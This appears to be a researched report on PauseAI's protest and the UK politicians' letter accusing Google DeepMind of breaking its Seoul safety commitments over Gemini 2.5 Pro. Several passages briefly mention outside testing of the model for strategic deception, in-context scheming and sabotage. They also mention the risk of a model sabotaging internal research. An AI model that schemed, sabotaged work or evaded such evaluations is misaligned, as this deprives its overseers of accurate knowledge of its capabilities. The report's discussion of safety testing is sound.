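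The protesters mostly talked to the paper about AI in general. Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia and lobbies the US Congress on AI, said that AI would kill everyone unless governments regulated it soon. He wanted AI companies regulated like "a meat packer or a hairdresser", and complained that new models go out "with no one looking at it at all". That last remark was an exaggeration in Google's case, because the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro itself and had paid outside groups to examine the May preview. His point about regulation was stronger, since Google had needed nobody's approval to release the model.

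Tom Bibby, who handled PauseAI's communications, said it was "incredibly likely" that everyone would die if anyone built an AI that people don't know how to control. Hughes said that law graduates in Germany were struggling to find work because firms used AI for entry-level tasks, and that call centres and supermarkets would follow.

None of this contradicts the narrower complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI had said in its invitation that existing models weren't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, and Bibby was talking about future ones. But a passer-by could easily have thought the protest was about human extinction or unemployment rather than a late safety report.

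### How many people came

PauseAI advertised "more than 100 attendees", and before the protest its event page showed 100 people as going. Turnout was probably about 60, the figure in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, a roundup of protests from that summer. Two journalistic accounts from 2026 are vaguer but consistent with that figure. *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever*, an MIT Technology Review article reposted by Infotechzy, gives "a few dozen people", and Transformer reported "just a few dozen".

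The shortfall looks like the usual gap between how many people sign up for an event and how many attend. PauseCon had a similar gap, with 96 people listed on the event page and 50 to 60 attending.

It's unclear how much support the protest had among Londoners. About as many people attended it as had attended PauseCon, and PauseAI had planned for the conference attendees to join. Nobody published a count of people who went to both. If most of the PauseCon volunteers went to the protest, most of the protesters were committed members, some from abroad, and few were Londoners drawn by the Gemini affair.

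The protest was still a success by PauseAI's own standards. The UK chapter's previous largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people, so PauseAI's later claim that this was the "biggest protest yet" is believable for the chapter. In its September newsletter, the group called it "the largest AI safety protest ever". That may also be true, but only because protests specifically about AI safety had been so small. The MIT Technology Review reporter first came across anti-AI protesters in May 2023, when two or three of them stood outside a talk by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

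### One protest or several

Some accounts refer to PauseAI's "protests" against Google DeepMind, but 30 June was the only London demonstration in this campaign. In its index of pages, PauseAI lists just one protest over the broken promises. Several other events are easy to confuse with it:

- In May 2023, PauseAI supporters protested at Google DeepMind over several days. They wanted a summit on pausing AI development, and the Seoul commitments didn't exist yet.
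- In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside the London office to demand an end to the race towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. PauseAI expressed respect for the strikers but said it was not behind the action.
- In February 2026, PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, marched past several AI companies' offices in King's Cross, with different demands.

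A mistake on PauseAI's website may have added to the confusion. The first version of the protest page gave the date as "the 30th of July" in the opening line and as 30 June further down (PauseAI, 2025).

### The written case

PauseAI set out its accusation in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a short web page whose first version is dated the day of the protest. Most of the page is a timeline, from the model's release in March to the technical reports of the spring and early summer. PauseAI based its argument on two paragraphs of the Seoul commitments and made a different charge under each.

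Under paragraph I, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it. PauseAI wrote that Google had violated "the spirit" of this paragraph because it published its first safety report "almost a month" (22 days) after the public got access to the model and didn't mention external testing in that report.

PauseAI conceded a good deal by using the word "spirit", because paragraph I is about doing the assessment and the group's two reasons are about publishing it. Google had said that it tested the model before release, and PauseAI's timeline included this without disputing it. To show a breach of the letter of paragraph I, PauseAI would have needed evidence that Google skipped the assessment or did it late, which no outsider had. It could still argue that a risk assessment does the public little good if it is published weeks after people start using the model.

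Paragraph VIII commits companies to explaining "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. PauseAI wrote that Google had "explicitly violated" this commitment by not stating whether governments were involved in its safety testing "even after being asked directly by reporters". The charge does not depend on what Google did in private, because Fortune had already reported the company's silence.

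Elsewhere on the page, PauseAI was less careful and made a stronger accusation than the one it argued for. It wrote in the opening sentence that the release "violated" Google's commitments, without qualification, and further down that Google had "effectively ignored" both paragraphs. It distinguished the spirit of the commitments from the letter only in the conclusion.

PauseAI's immediate request was modest. In the final wording of its invitation, it asked Google to "publish timely and transparent reports" on its pre-deployment safety tests, and added three more specific demands, which the August letter to the company largely repeated. In the next paragraph, PauseAI gave its ultimate goal as a moratorium on frontier AI development, but wrote that "we need one thing right now: basic accountability".

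Presenting the two together was honest, but it confused at least one observer. The roundup that gives the figure of 60 also describes PauseAI as "not specifically in favor of an AI moratorium" and says its members' views range from more regulation to a complete stop. Individual members may well differ, but PauseAI made its own position clear in its invitation.

### How PauseAI changed its wording

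PauseAI published its invitation on an events site and its own website, and revised both. The differences are short, but they change the meaning substantially.

| Subject | Early event page | First website version | Revised wording on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Google pledged at Seoul | Testing "with independent third-party evaluators before release" | The same | Testing, and to "consider results" from such evaluators "as appropriate" |
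| The April model card | "No mention of external evaluations" | "Some internal evaluations" but no external ones | The same as the first website version |
| The White House and Hiroshima pledges | Google "appears to have violated" them | The same | Google appears to have violated them "at least in spirit" |
| What PauseAI asked for | "Proper external testing" before release, and transparent reports | The same | Timely and transparent reports on Google's pre-deployment tests |

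The change in the first row matters most. If Google had pledged testing with independent evaluators before release, proof that no outsider tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March would be enough to show a broken promise. Under the actual Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, a critic would also have to show that outside results were appropriate for this model and that Google failed to consider them.

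The early wording also made the request look simpler than it was. PauseAI said it was asking "just that Google honour the promises they've already made", but it then asked for external testing before release, which paragraph I doesn't require. The nearest support is in the preamble, where the companies affirmed external red-teaming as a best practice. PauseAI didn't cite that passage. The revised request is closer to the text, although Google hadn't agreed to a deadline for reports on individual models either.

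PauseAI seems to have known the correct wording, at least by the time it wrote its full case. The first version of *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* already quoted paragraph I with "as appropriate" included. The error was in the invitation, which more people were likely to read. A group accusing a company of breaking its word has a particular reason to quote it accurately, because otherwise the company can answer the misquotation and ignore the rest of the accusation.

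The correction probably came shortly before the protest, since the reworded event page links to a guide for participants. It came too late for the local press. On 27 June, Foot's preview of the event in the Islington Tribune, *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*, reported PauseAI's claim that the companies had agreed "to allow independent bodies to test models before they were released". The paper's article of 4 July described the promise as "rigorous testing" and full transparency, and did not mention independent bodies. By August, PauseAI UK had included the words "as appropriate" in the letter that politicians signed.

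PauseAI left some overstatements in the revision. It still wrote that Google had promised "full transparency about the process", although the Seoul text lets companies withhold information for reasons of safety or commercial secrecy. It also kept the claim that Google "refused to answer" Fortune's question about governments, though in the timeline it wrote, more accurately, that Google "does not answer".

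### The press and Google's reply

The protest got modest coverage, though more than PauseAI's 2023 demonstration in King's Cross, which only the Islington Tribune reported. Business Insider's headline compared the regulation of AI companies unfavourably with that of sandwich shops. Bergman made the same complaint using meat packers and hairdressers, and it is simpler to explain in a headline than paragraph VIII of a voluntary agreement.

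The Tribune's two articles also focus on the call for a pause. Their headlines are about putting "the brakes on AI" and a "stark warning" from protesters who want a pause. Each article covers the Seoul commitments in a couple of sentences and doesn't name Gemini 2.5 Pro. The coverage therefore publicised PauseAI's ultimate aim more than its immediate request. Miller had tried to connect the two beforehand by inviting people to show that they "will not accept dangerous violations of safety commitments".

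Google DeepMind replied to the Tribune without addressing the accusation. A spokesperson said the company was committed to developing AI "safely and securely to benefit society", continued to "evolve" its testing and reporting as the technology changed, and would keep providing information to support responsible use of its models. The Tribune printed the same statement on 27 June, before the protest, and again on 4 July, so the company apparently saw no reason to add to it afterwards. The Tribune didn't report anyone from the company coming out to speak to the protesters.

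The statement did not mention Seoul, Gemini 2.5 Pro or outside testers. The remark about evolving could be a partial defence, because the Seoul signatories agreed that their approaches "may evolve" as the science develops. But they also agreed to be open about such changes and explain them in public updates, and Google DeepMind gave the Tribune no reasons.

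## 29 August 2025: the letter from UK politicians and DeepMind's reply

While PauseAI was preparing its protest, MPs began asking the government about Google's conduct. On 24 June 2025 one asked Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, whether he would talk to Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments, according to *Google* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, answered on 2 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". Also on 2 July, Kyle was asked what assessment he had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark's answer of 7 July, also on Parallel Parliament, repeats her earlier one word for word.

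Clark added that UK AISI was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers. She welcomed Google's latest framework and its plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She did not give the assessment the MP had asked for. UK AISI is part of the technology department, so ministers could presumably have found out whether and when Google had given it Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark didn't mention this, and Google made the answer public more than seven weeks later.

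### The letter and its three demands

PauseAI UK wrote the letter and addressed it to Sir Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The group's volunteers emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. It presumably approached peers and bishops another way, since they have no constituents. PauseAI UK gave TIME magazine an exclusive look at the text before publishing it on 29 August.

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It linked the charge to paragraph VIII, under which companies explain what part outsiders play in assessing their models. It also cited the promises to assess models before deploying them and to provide "public transparency", but left out the exceptions to the transparency promise for safety and commercial secrecy.

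PauseAI UK had narrowed its case since June. Its invitation to the protest had mentioned the White House and Hiroshima pledges and a moratorium, but the letter leaves them out. In a paragraph on the larger danger, PauseAI UK reminded Hassabis that he had said artificial general intelligence might arrive within five years. The group added that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, put the chance of human extinction from advanced AI at 10% or more.

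Another paragraph is about the word "experimental". Google's Tulsee Doshi had explained in April that Google used experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the production launch, when it would publish a model card. But TIME pointed out that only days earlier, Google had given the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and had written on X that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap". A release on that scale isn't limited in any ordinary sense, and in this case it is hard to dispute PauseAI UK's argument that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

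The letter ends with nearly the same three demands as the June protest: a definition of deployment that covers any publicly accessible model, a timeline for future safety reports, and details of who tested each release and when.

The request for a timeline was mild. PauseAI UK didn't ask for a report on the day of release, so Google could have met the demand by promising one within, for example, two months. That would have allowed more time than Google took with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first model card came out after 22 days. A timeline would still have given outsiders a date to hold the company to.

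Naming the testers would have been a bigger change, since Google had named none in its June technical report. Some testers, particularly those who work on weapons, may prefer to stay anonymous, and PauseAI UK made no exception for them.

### What the letter gets wrong

PauseAI UK wrote that the model card appeared "a month later", but the gap was 22 days, from 25 March to 16 April. The group had the correct date in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the background document that accompanied the letter.

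It may have merged two versions of the card, since Google's first update came out on 28 April. PauseAI UK's complaint that the card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations" fits that update better than the first version, because the update mentions outside testers briefly and the first version doesn't mention them at all. Either way, the mistake has little effect on the charge, because the Seoul commitments set no deadline between 22 days and a month.

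Leaving out the June technical report was a more serious fault. Google had published it ten weeks before the letter, with several pages on what outside groups had tested and found. A politician who read only the letter would have thought that Google had published nothing more on the subject since the thin card in April. In the background document, PauseAI did mention "further technical reports" and correctly pointed out that none of them names the testers. By late August, the accurate complaint was that Google's account of outside testing was late and incomplete, a milder criticism than the one the politicians signed.

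PauseAI UK also wrote that Google would be "among the first to abandon" the standards it had helped to set, but did not compare Google with other companies. The claim is defensible, though Google wasn't the first. TIME noted that OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool that February and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Who signed

TIME reported 60 signatories on the day of publication. The list on PauseAI UK's page later grew to 63. PauseAI wrote in its September newsletter that another MP had signed that week. The group also counts four civil society organisations as supporters.

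Most of the politicians were not MPs. The 63 names divide as follows:

| Legislature | Signatories | Total members | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 14 MPs | 650 | 2% |
| House of Lords | 20 peers and 2 bishops | over 800 | under 3% |
| Scottish Parliament | 10 | 129 | 8% |
| Welsh Parliament | 7 | 60 | 12% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 10 | 90 | 11% |

Relative to the size of each legislature, support for the letter was strongest in the Welsh Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly. Any British law on frontier AI would almost certainly come from the UK Parliament, and 27 of the 63 signatories sit elsewhere, which limits the letter's practical influence.

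The signatories came from more than ten parties, as PauseAI said. The ten from Northern Ireland alone belonged to five, from the Democratic Unionists to the socialist People Before Profit. The 14 MPs who signed were not typical of the Commons. They included all four Green MPs and all four from Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. The other six were three Labour MPs, two Conservatives and an independent. Labour was in government with around 400 MPs, and none of the three who signed was a minister.

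Several signatories had held senior posts. Lord Browne of Ladyton is a former defence secretary, and Baroness Foster is a former first minister of Northern Ireland. George Freeman, a Conservative, was a minister in the technology department when Britain held the 2023 Bletchley summit, which began the series of summits at which Google made its promises.

PauseAI UK published statements from six of the signatories. Lord Browne warned of "a dangerous race to deploy increasingly powerful AI without proper safeguards" if companies like Google treated the commitments as optional. Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner, wrote that "voluntary safety promises only work if they're transparent", and that people needed to know the timeline and who had done the testing. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, wrote that ethics "cannot be an afterthought in AI development". Baroness Chakrabarti, Ben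 Lake and Sir Desmond Swayne wrote about openness or keeping promises. None of the six mentioned a pause or human extinction.

So the list is weak evidence of support for PauseAI's main aim. It is better evidence that politicians who agree on little else thought a company should keep a public safety promise, and were willing to say so about Google by name. It is harder to judge how widespread that view was, because PauseAI UK hasn't published the number of politicians it asked, and signing an open letter is easy for a politician to do. The signatures also don't show whether Google broke the commitments, because the signatories apparently had no more information than the public did, and the text they signed omitted the June report.

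Croft went further than the others in an interview with TIME. He asked readers to imagine a car maker releasing a vehicle so that the public could report crashes and brake failures. Like Sandra Wachter's comparison in April, this leaves out the tests that Google said it had run before release. But Croft objected to involving the public in experiments, and Google had described the release as a way to collect feedback. He also asked how much of Google's AI spending went on public safety and how much on computing power, but TIME printed no answer.

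### What Google DeepMind told reporters

Google DeepMind responded through the press. A spokesperson told TIME by email that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson described the safety checks on Google's models as "rigorous", said that UK AISI and other outside testers carried out some of them, and added that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company sent Fortune much the same statement that day, adding that it stood by its testing and reporting processes, which it described as transparent.

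In April, Nolan and Kahn had asked Google whether government testers had evaluated the model, and Google had left the question unanswered. The spokesperson now told TIME that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and a "diverse group of external experts", including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

The most important new fact to come out of the campaign so far was that UK AISI, which tests models for the British government, had got the model no earlier than the public. Until this came out, outsiders didn't know whether UK AISI had seen the model at all, because Google's June report was ambiguous about government testing. The letter's signatories had complained only that Google wouldn't confirm whether UK AISI had taken part.

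The answer helped Google in one respect, since the company had at last stated that a government was involved, but it was otherwise damaging. Early access was central to UK AISI's work, and in the spring of 2024 Google DeepMind had a reputation as the developer that provided it. A year later, it had not given UK AISI early access to its most capable model to date.

The spokesperson's emailed statement said that the outside checks happen "as part of our development process". Without the detail in TIME, most readers would have taken this to mean before the public can use the model. The phrase is misleading because the model tested was already in public use. It is still defensible, since Google kept revising Gemini 2.5 Pro until June and UK AISI could have tested an interim version.

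The spokesperson's statement was also broader than Google's own report supports. It referred to Google's models in general and to the whole Gemini 2.5 family, which includes the smaller Flash models. In June, Google had written that its external testing programme covers the most capable models with the largest jumps in ability, and that it had not done external safety testing on the Flash models. UK AISI may have tested Flash separately, or Google may have arranged tests over the summer, but the spokesperson didn't claim either.

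Google also did not say when, after 25 March, it gave UK AISI the model, which version UK AISI tested, or what UK AISI found. The date matters because the meaning of "deployment" is disputed, and PauseAI UK has demanded a definition. UK AISI had no pre-deployment access if Google deployed the model on 25 March, but may well have had it if deployment means the general release in June.

### When the private testers had the model

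Google did not tell TIME when Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis got access to the model, so they may or may not have had it before its release.

In its June report, Google described an unnamed group that had tested the model for strategic deception, in-context scheming and sabotage. In-context scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that the model picks up from its instructions or surroundings. The group was very probably Apollo Research, because *Scheming research* describes Apollo's tests of several OpenAI models under the same three headings. The 6 May preview was the only version that Google named as tested by the outside groups.

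That doesn't rule out earlier access. Apollo often tests models before release. Its page lists 16 system card entries, several of which concern unfinished versions. The entries cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but none from Google, so they don't show when Apollo worked on Gemini. They show that Apollo is happy to have its name attached to its findings, so if Google had a reason to keep Apollo anonymous in June, it probably wasn't that Apollo objected to being named.

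There is even less information about Dreadnode and Vaultis. Dreadnode specialises in AI security, which would fit the cybersecurity testing in the June report, but that is a guess. Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three organisations again in December, among the outside experts it works with on testing.

It seems likely that no private group tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March, because Google didn't mention such a test even when the press and 60 politicians were accusing it of neglecting outside evaluation. But Google's silence is limited evidence, since the company had also said nothing for months about UK AISI. Google could settle the question by publishing the test dates.

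### No public answer to the signatories

PauseAI UK closed the letter by telling Hassabis it awaited his response and "concrete actions". There is no public sign that he responded, and in June 2026 the group's page for the letter still had no reply from him or Google. He may have answered privately, and chief executives commonly leave open letters to the press office. As a result, the politicians learned Google's position from reporters.

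That position met only a small part of the demands. The spokesperson named one government agency and three private testers, but the word "including" meant the list might be incomplete, and PauseAI UK had also asked for exact dates. In the statements TIME and Fortune printed, the company didn't define "deployment" or offer a timeline for future reports.

### How the press told the story

TIME and Fortune both presented the dispute as mainly about a late safety report. Both articles first cite the pledge to "publicly report" what models can do, along with risk assessments. The quoted words come from the list of best practices in the preamble to the Seoul commitments, which sets no deadline. PauseAI UK had instead based its accusation on paragraph VIII. A late report is easier to explain to readers than an incomplete account of who tested a model, but this framing made it easy for Google's defenders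 to reply, as some soon did online, that Google had published a report and had never promised a date.

TIME was more exact about the dates than PauseAI UK, giving both the 22-day wait for the first model card and the longer wait for the dangerous-capability results. It also reported the disclosure about UK AISI, well down the article. Nolan's article for Fortune includes the company's claim that UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5, but not that the testing came after release. Anyone who read only Fortune could reasonably have concluded that the British government had checked the model before release.

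The legal and regulatory news service MLex was clearest about who made the accusation. *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025) attributes it to PauseAI UK, in a letter signed by 60 lawmakers. TIME's opening sentence attributes it to the parliamentarians, which is fair because they signed the letter, but makes the letter sound more like Parliament's own initiative than it was.

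Several mistakes recur in the coverage:

- TIME and Nolan both dated the Seoul summit to February 2024, and Telecomlive's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety pledge in UK* repeated the date. The summit was in May, and the UK government announced the companies' commitments on its opening day, 21 May. The reporters may have been thinking of the Paris summit, which was in February 2025.
- Howays' *60 UK MPs Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledges* (2025) turned all the signatories into MPs. Only 14 of the 63 on the final list were.
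- Telecomlive wrote of "over half a dozen" lawmakers beneath a headline with the figure of "60-plus". It probably meant five dozen.
- Nolan wrote that Google's longer report appeared months after the full version of the model. It came months after the experimental release, but in the same month as the final version.

None of these errors changes the substance of the accusation, but the one about MPs exaggerates its political support, since 60 MPs would have been almost a tenth of the House of Commons.

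Both magazines pointed out that other AI companies had also fallen short on safety reporting. TIME's most striking example was Elon Musk's xAI, which had released Grok 4 in July and had yet to publish any safety report for it. Joseph Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK had chosen Google because it was nearby. Google DeepMind's London headquarters also made it a natural subject for British politicians.

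Miller also said that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for "real regulation". Kyle had once taken a similar view. During the 2024 election campaign, he said he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. But by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI while it sought to align itself with the Trump administration. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary about a week after the letter came out.

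## Did Google break the Seoul commitments? The text against the record

No court, regulator or government has ruled on whether Google broke the Seoul commitments. The commitments don't assign anyone to judge compliance, and when MPs asked a British minister for an assessment in July 2025, the minister didn't give one. Answering the question therefore means comparing the text, as AGORA reproduces it, with what Google did.

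A company can keep to the wording of a promise and still defeat its purpose. PauseAI recognised this when it accused Google of violating the spirit of paragraph I but "explicitly" violating paragraph VIII. The purpose of a voluntary commitment matters a great deal because nobody can sue over the wording, and the company mainly risks losing trust. The wording also matters because Google agreed to it, and not to the stronger wording that campaigners would have liked.

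### Whether the "experimental" release was a deployment

Most of the charge depends on whether Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 or only in June, when it released the final version. If the June date counts, Google published the April model card before deployment.

The Seoul text doesn't define "deploy", and Google can point out that releasing a model in stages is a safety measure. In its April report to the OECD, Google (2025) described testing a model internally, then giving it to trusted outside testers, "then opening up to a small portion of our user base". A small release can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss while exposing few people to them. On this view, an experimental release is part of assessing a model, so it makes little sense to require a complete assessment first.

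But Google introduced those steps as "a gradual approach to deployment", which suggests that deployment has already begun once some of the public have the model. Google's example of a phased release was Gemini 2.0, which it had introduced through trusted testers and in selected countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't follow that pattern, as TIME reported that Google had given it to all free users within days of the launch.

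Under Paragraph I, companies should also consider a model's "foreseeable use and misuse". People can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. If calling a model "experimental" meant that its release didn't count as deployment, a company could put off every duty tied to deployment for as long as it liked.

PauseAI UK counts a model as deployed once it is publicly accessible. The Seoul signatories never adopted that definition, but it is the most sensible reading of the word they used, and by that definition Google deployed the model on 25 March. A trial with a few hundred selected testers would be a harder case, but the definition doesn't cover it.

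### The late reports and the argument on LessWrong

The signatories set a deadline for their safety frameworks but none for their promise to "publicly report" what a model can do. Google had published its main safety results by the end of April and a long technical report by mid-June. Read literally, the text did not require Google to publish any sooner.

The case against Google is that a report can come too late to serve its purpose. When a contract sets no deadline, courts often require the parties to act within a reasonable time. The Seoul commitments aren't a contract, but the same common sense applies. How long is reasonable depends on who is reading the report. Someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know its limitations on the first day, while a researcher checking the company's judgement loses less by waiting a few weeks.

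People who work on AI safety also disagreed about this. In September 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who had run AI Lab Watch, a website that graded AI companies on safety, criticised the letter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Several commenters there defended the letter.

Stein-Perlman's main objection was that Google might not have broken any commitment. Neither the pledge that TIME quoted nor the White House pledge requires a company to report at the time it releases a model. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that Google might have broken paragraph I, depending on the facts and on what "assess the risks" means.

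One reply was that most people would take a promise to inform the public to mean informing them in time to be useful, and that the natural time is the release. If a company makes a promise knowing how people will understand it, it can't fairly fall back on the literal words later. This is a good argument about trust. It assumes people understood the promise this way, and at least some informed observers did expect a report with the model, including the two Fortune reporters who asked for one in April.

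Another comment was that Google could have prevented the misunderstanding by saying, when it signed, that it would publish within two months of a release, or that it would test its most powerful model every four months instead of testing each new one. Google's policy of testing at regular intervals resembles the second suggestion, but it doesn't govern when Google publishes the results.

Stein-Perlman, who disliked the letter, also worried that a release-day deadline would make companies rush their tests and push safety staff into the wrong priorities, and preferred a deadline a month after release. Google's record was mixed even by that standard. Its first model card came 22 days after release, within the deadline, but its dangerous-capability results came after 34 days and the technical report's account of outside testing after 84.

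The worry about rushing applies only if the release date is fixed. A company could hold the model back until its testers had finished, though it would risk losing business to competitors.

A defender of the letter replied that the month's delay mattered less in itself than as a sign that Google hadn't tested the model thoroughly before release and that no outsider had tested it at all. The timing alone is weak evidence for this, since outsiders can't tell whether the testing was slow or only the writing.

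Stein-Perlman's objection about internal use is more fundamental. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, often to write code and do research. A model could cause serious harm at that stage, for example if it sabotaged that work or was stolen. Stein-Perlman thought most of the risk came from internal use, which would make the public release a poor time to demand information.

The reply was that openness about public releases is better than nothing, and that campaigners have more leverage there because Google's promise concerned external releases. That description of the promise is not quite right, because Paragraph I covers the whole "AI lifecycle", including before and during training "as appropriate", and nothing in the text limits "deploy" to public release.

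Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, examined this part of the commitments in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025). He suggested that before training begins, companies could disclose how capable they expect a model to be, whether it is likely to approach a risk threshold, and how they will watch for surprises. Stein-Perlman's point therefore means Google's duties under the Seoul text start earlier, and it doesn't excuse a late report. The public release of Gemini 2.5 Pro still mattered because that was when members of the public could begin to misuse the model.

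Stein-Perlman also objected that other companies were doing far worse. After reading the replies, Stein-Perlman apologised for criticising the letter without reading everything and agreed that, on balance, Google "didn't fully comply" with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5. Stein-Perlman added that they personally might not care much about these commitments.

The concession deserves some weight because it came from a well-informed critic of the letter, but it doesn't settle whether Google was late. It followed a reply about UK AISI's access and Google's silence on government testing, and nobody in the exchange found a deadline in the text of the commitments.

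Google therefore followed the wording on reports but served their purpose badly. Worst of all, people used the model for 34 days without knowing about the cyber alert.

### Whether Google assessed the model before release

Google told reporters in April, and repeated in its first model card, that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. Nobody has produced evidence that it didn't, and some of the tests were reasonably independent of the people who built the model. In its assurance evaluations, Google withholds the test prompts from the development team and shares only general findings, so that developers can't tune the model to pass. A claim that Google released the model without any assessment would be wrong.

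The commitments are mainly about severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and here it's harder to tell whether Google broke them. Google argued that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, showed that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. It's debatable whether that counts as assessing the risks of Gemini 2.5.

In Google's favour, paragraph I requires companies to "assess" risks but doesn't prescribe a method, and a forecast based on an earlier model is a kind of assessment. Companies also agreed in paragraph II to monitor "how close" a model is to a threshold, and Google's alert thresholds are a way to do that. The full tests later confirmed the forecast, finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached no critical capability level.

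There are several reasons to be less satisfied:

- Paragraph I says that assessments should consider "model capabilities". A forecast from Gemini 2.0 assumes a limit on how much more capable the new model is, when that is one of the things an assessment should find out.
- Google's policy was to test again after an exceptional jump in ability, and it later described Gemini 2.5 Pro as markedly better across the board.
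- Google had improved its tests for deceptive alignment so much since Gemini 2.0 that it called the two sets of results "incomparable". In that area, its forecast relied on tests that it had since replaced.
- Google had no dedicated test for whether a model could greatly speed up AI research. Even after testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, its answer on that level was "likely no", where its other answers were a plain "no".

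Nor does one correct forecast show that the safety margin was wide enough, since the model did pass the cyber alert threshold.

If Google completed the new tests before 25 March, it complied with paragraph I, and the only remaining complaint is that it published the results late. If it didn't, it released its most capable model based on content-safety tests and a forecast. Google's documents make the second possibility somewhat more likely. In that case, the assessment would be thin for a model that Google was promoting as a large advance, but it would be hard to call this a breach of the commitment's wording, which sets no minimum standard for an assessment.

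### Outside testers and UK AISI

Paragraph I says companies "should" consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". It doesn't say that those evaluations must be finished before deployment. Since risk assessment continues across a model's life, Google could use whatever UK AISI found after March to assess later versions. Giving UK AISI the model after its release therefore doesn't breach the wording.

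It also helps Google that its home government is American, so UK AISI has no special claim to its models. But Nolan and Kahn had asked in April about both the British and the American institutes. In August Google confirmed only that UK AISI had tested the model, so the public still didn't know whether the US government had.

The words "as appropriate" leave the decision to Google, but outsiders can still ask whether Google decided consistently. In its report to the OECD, Google wrote that it may use additional external evaluators when it needs their expertise for "an additional signal about a model's proximity to CCLs" (critical capability levels). A model that has just passed an alert threshold seems a clear example of that need.

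This is awkward for Google regardless of when it ran the tests. If it knew about the cyber alert before the release, it had reason under its own criterion to get an outside opinion first. If it didn't know, its assessment of severe risks was incomplete. Google could reply that "may" commits it to nothing, or that its own staff had all the expertise they needed. Both replies fit the wording, but neither is very reassuring.

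The purpose of early access is clearer than the wording. It gives testers who find a flaw a chance to persuade the company to fix it or delay the release, while after release they can only help limit the damage. A defender of the letter argued on LessWrong that without early access, UK AISI loses a large part of its reason for existing, which is somewhat overstated because UK AISI also tests models that are already public.

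The same defender thought it "a fairly safe bet" that no other outside evaluator had early access either. This, too, is a plausible inference, but Google's admission concerned only UK AISI. A company can hire a private tester under a confidentiality agreement and for a narrow task, so the government's late access is only a rough guide to whether others had early access.

Before any such admission, PauseAI wrote in its protest invitation that the release came with "No external evaluation". At the time, it could have known only that Google hadn't disclosed any.

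On the available evidence, Google kept to the wording of paragraph I on outside testing. However, it did not meet the paragraph's purpose in the case of UK AISI, and may not have met it at all.

### Explaining what governments did

In paragraph VIII, companies promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess the risks of their models. The paragraph has no "as appropriate" qualifier and no exceptions of its own, so it leaves Google less discretion than paragraph I does.

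Google's best defence is that it did explain, in general terms, how outsiders are involved. It submitted its report to the OECD on 22 April, 13 days after Fortune published its article. Google said in the report that outside groups design their own tests of its frontier models, some working full-time and others one or two days a week, and that their results go to its internal teams and governance groups. It also said academics and the public can take part through hacking events, research grants and rewards for reporting flaws. It added that it had worked with experts from industry, academia and government since the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

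PauseAI left this report out of its timeline, although it is the strongest evidence in Google's favor. If paragraph VIII asks only for an account of a company's usual practice, Google provided one within a month of releasing the model.

A general account can mislead people about a particular model. Google's example of government testing was Gemini 1.5, which "a government body" had examined. A reader in the spring of 2025 could reasonably have assumed that a government had also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, which would have been wrong, at least for Britain. The words "if at all" also imply that a company should say so when outsiders played no part, and Google could have answered the reporters' question in a sentence.

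Google did not say whether it had given the model to a government until 29 August, almost five months later. Paragraph VIII has no deadline, but the late answer is harder to excuse than the late reports. A safety report takes work, so some delay is understandable. Google must have known all along whether a government had the model, yet it published a model card, two updates and a long technical report in the meantime without saying so. It answered only when a magazine was about to publish a letter from 60 politicians. This looks more like a refusal that Google later reversed than a slow explanation.

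The silence in April may have an innocent reason. Google hasn't said when UK AISI received the model, so the institute may not have had it yet when the reporters asked. If so, the correct answer was "not yet", and giving it would also have counted as an explanation under paragraph VIII.

Google didn't invoke paragraph VII's exceptions for risk and commercial secrecy in its statements to TIME or Fortune, but it could try to. Paragraph VII covers openness about paragraph I, which includes external evaluation. It would be strange if paragraph VIII required a company to disclose a fact that paragraph VII allowed it to withhold.

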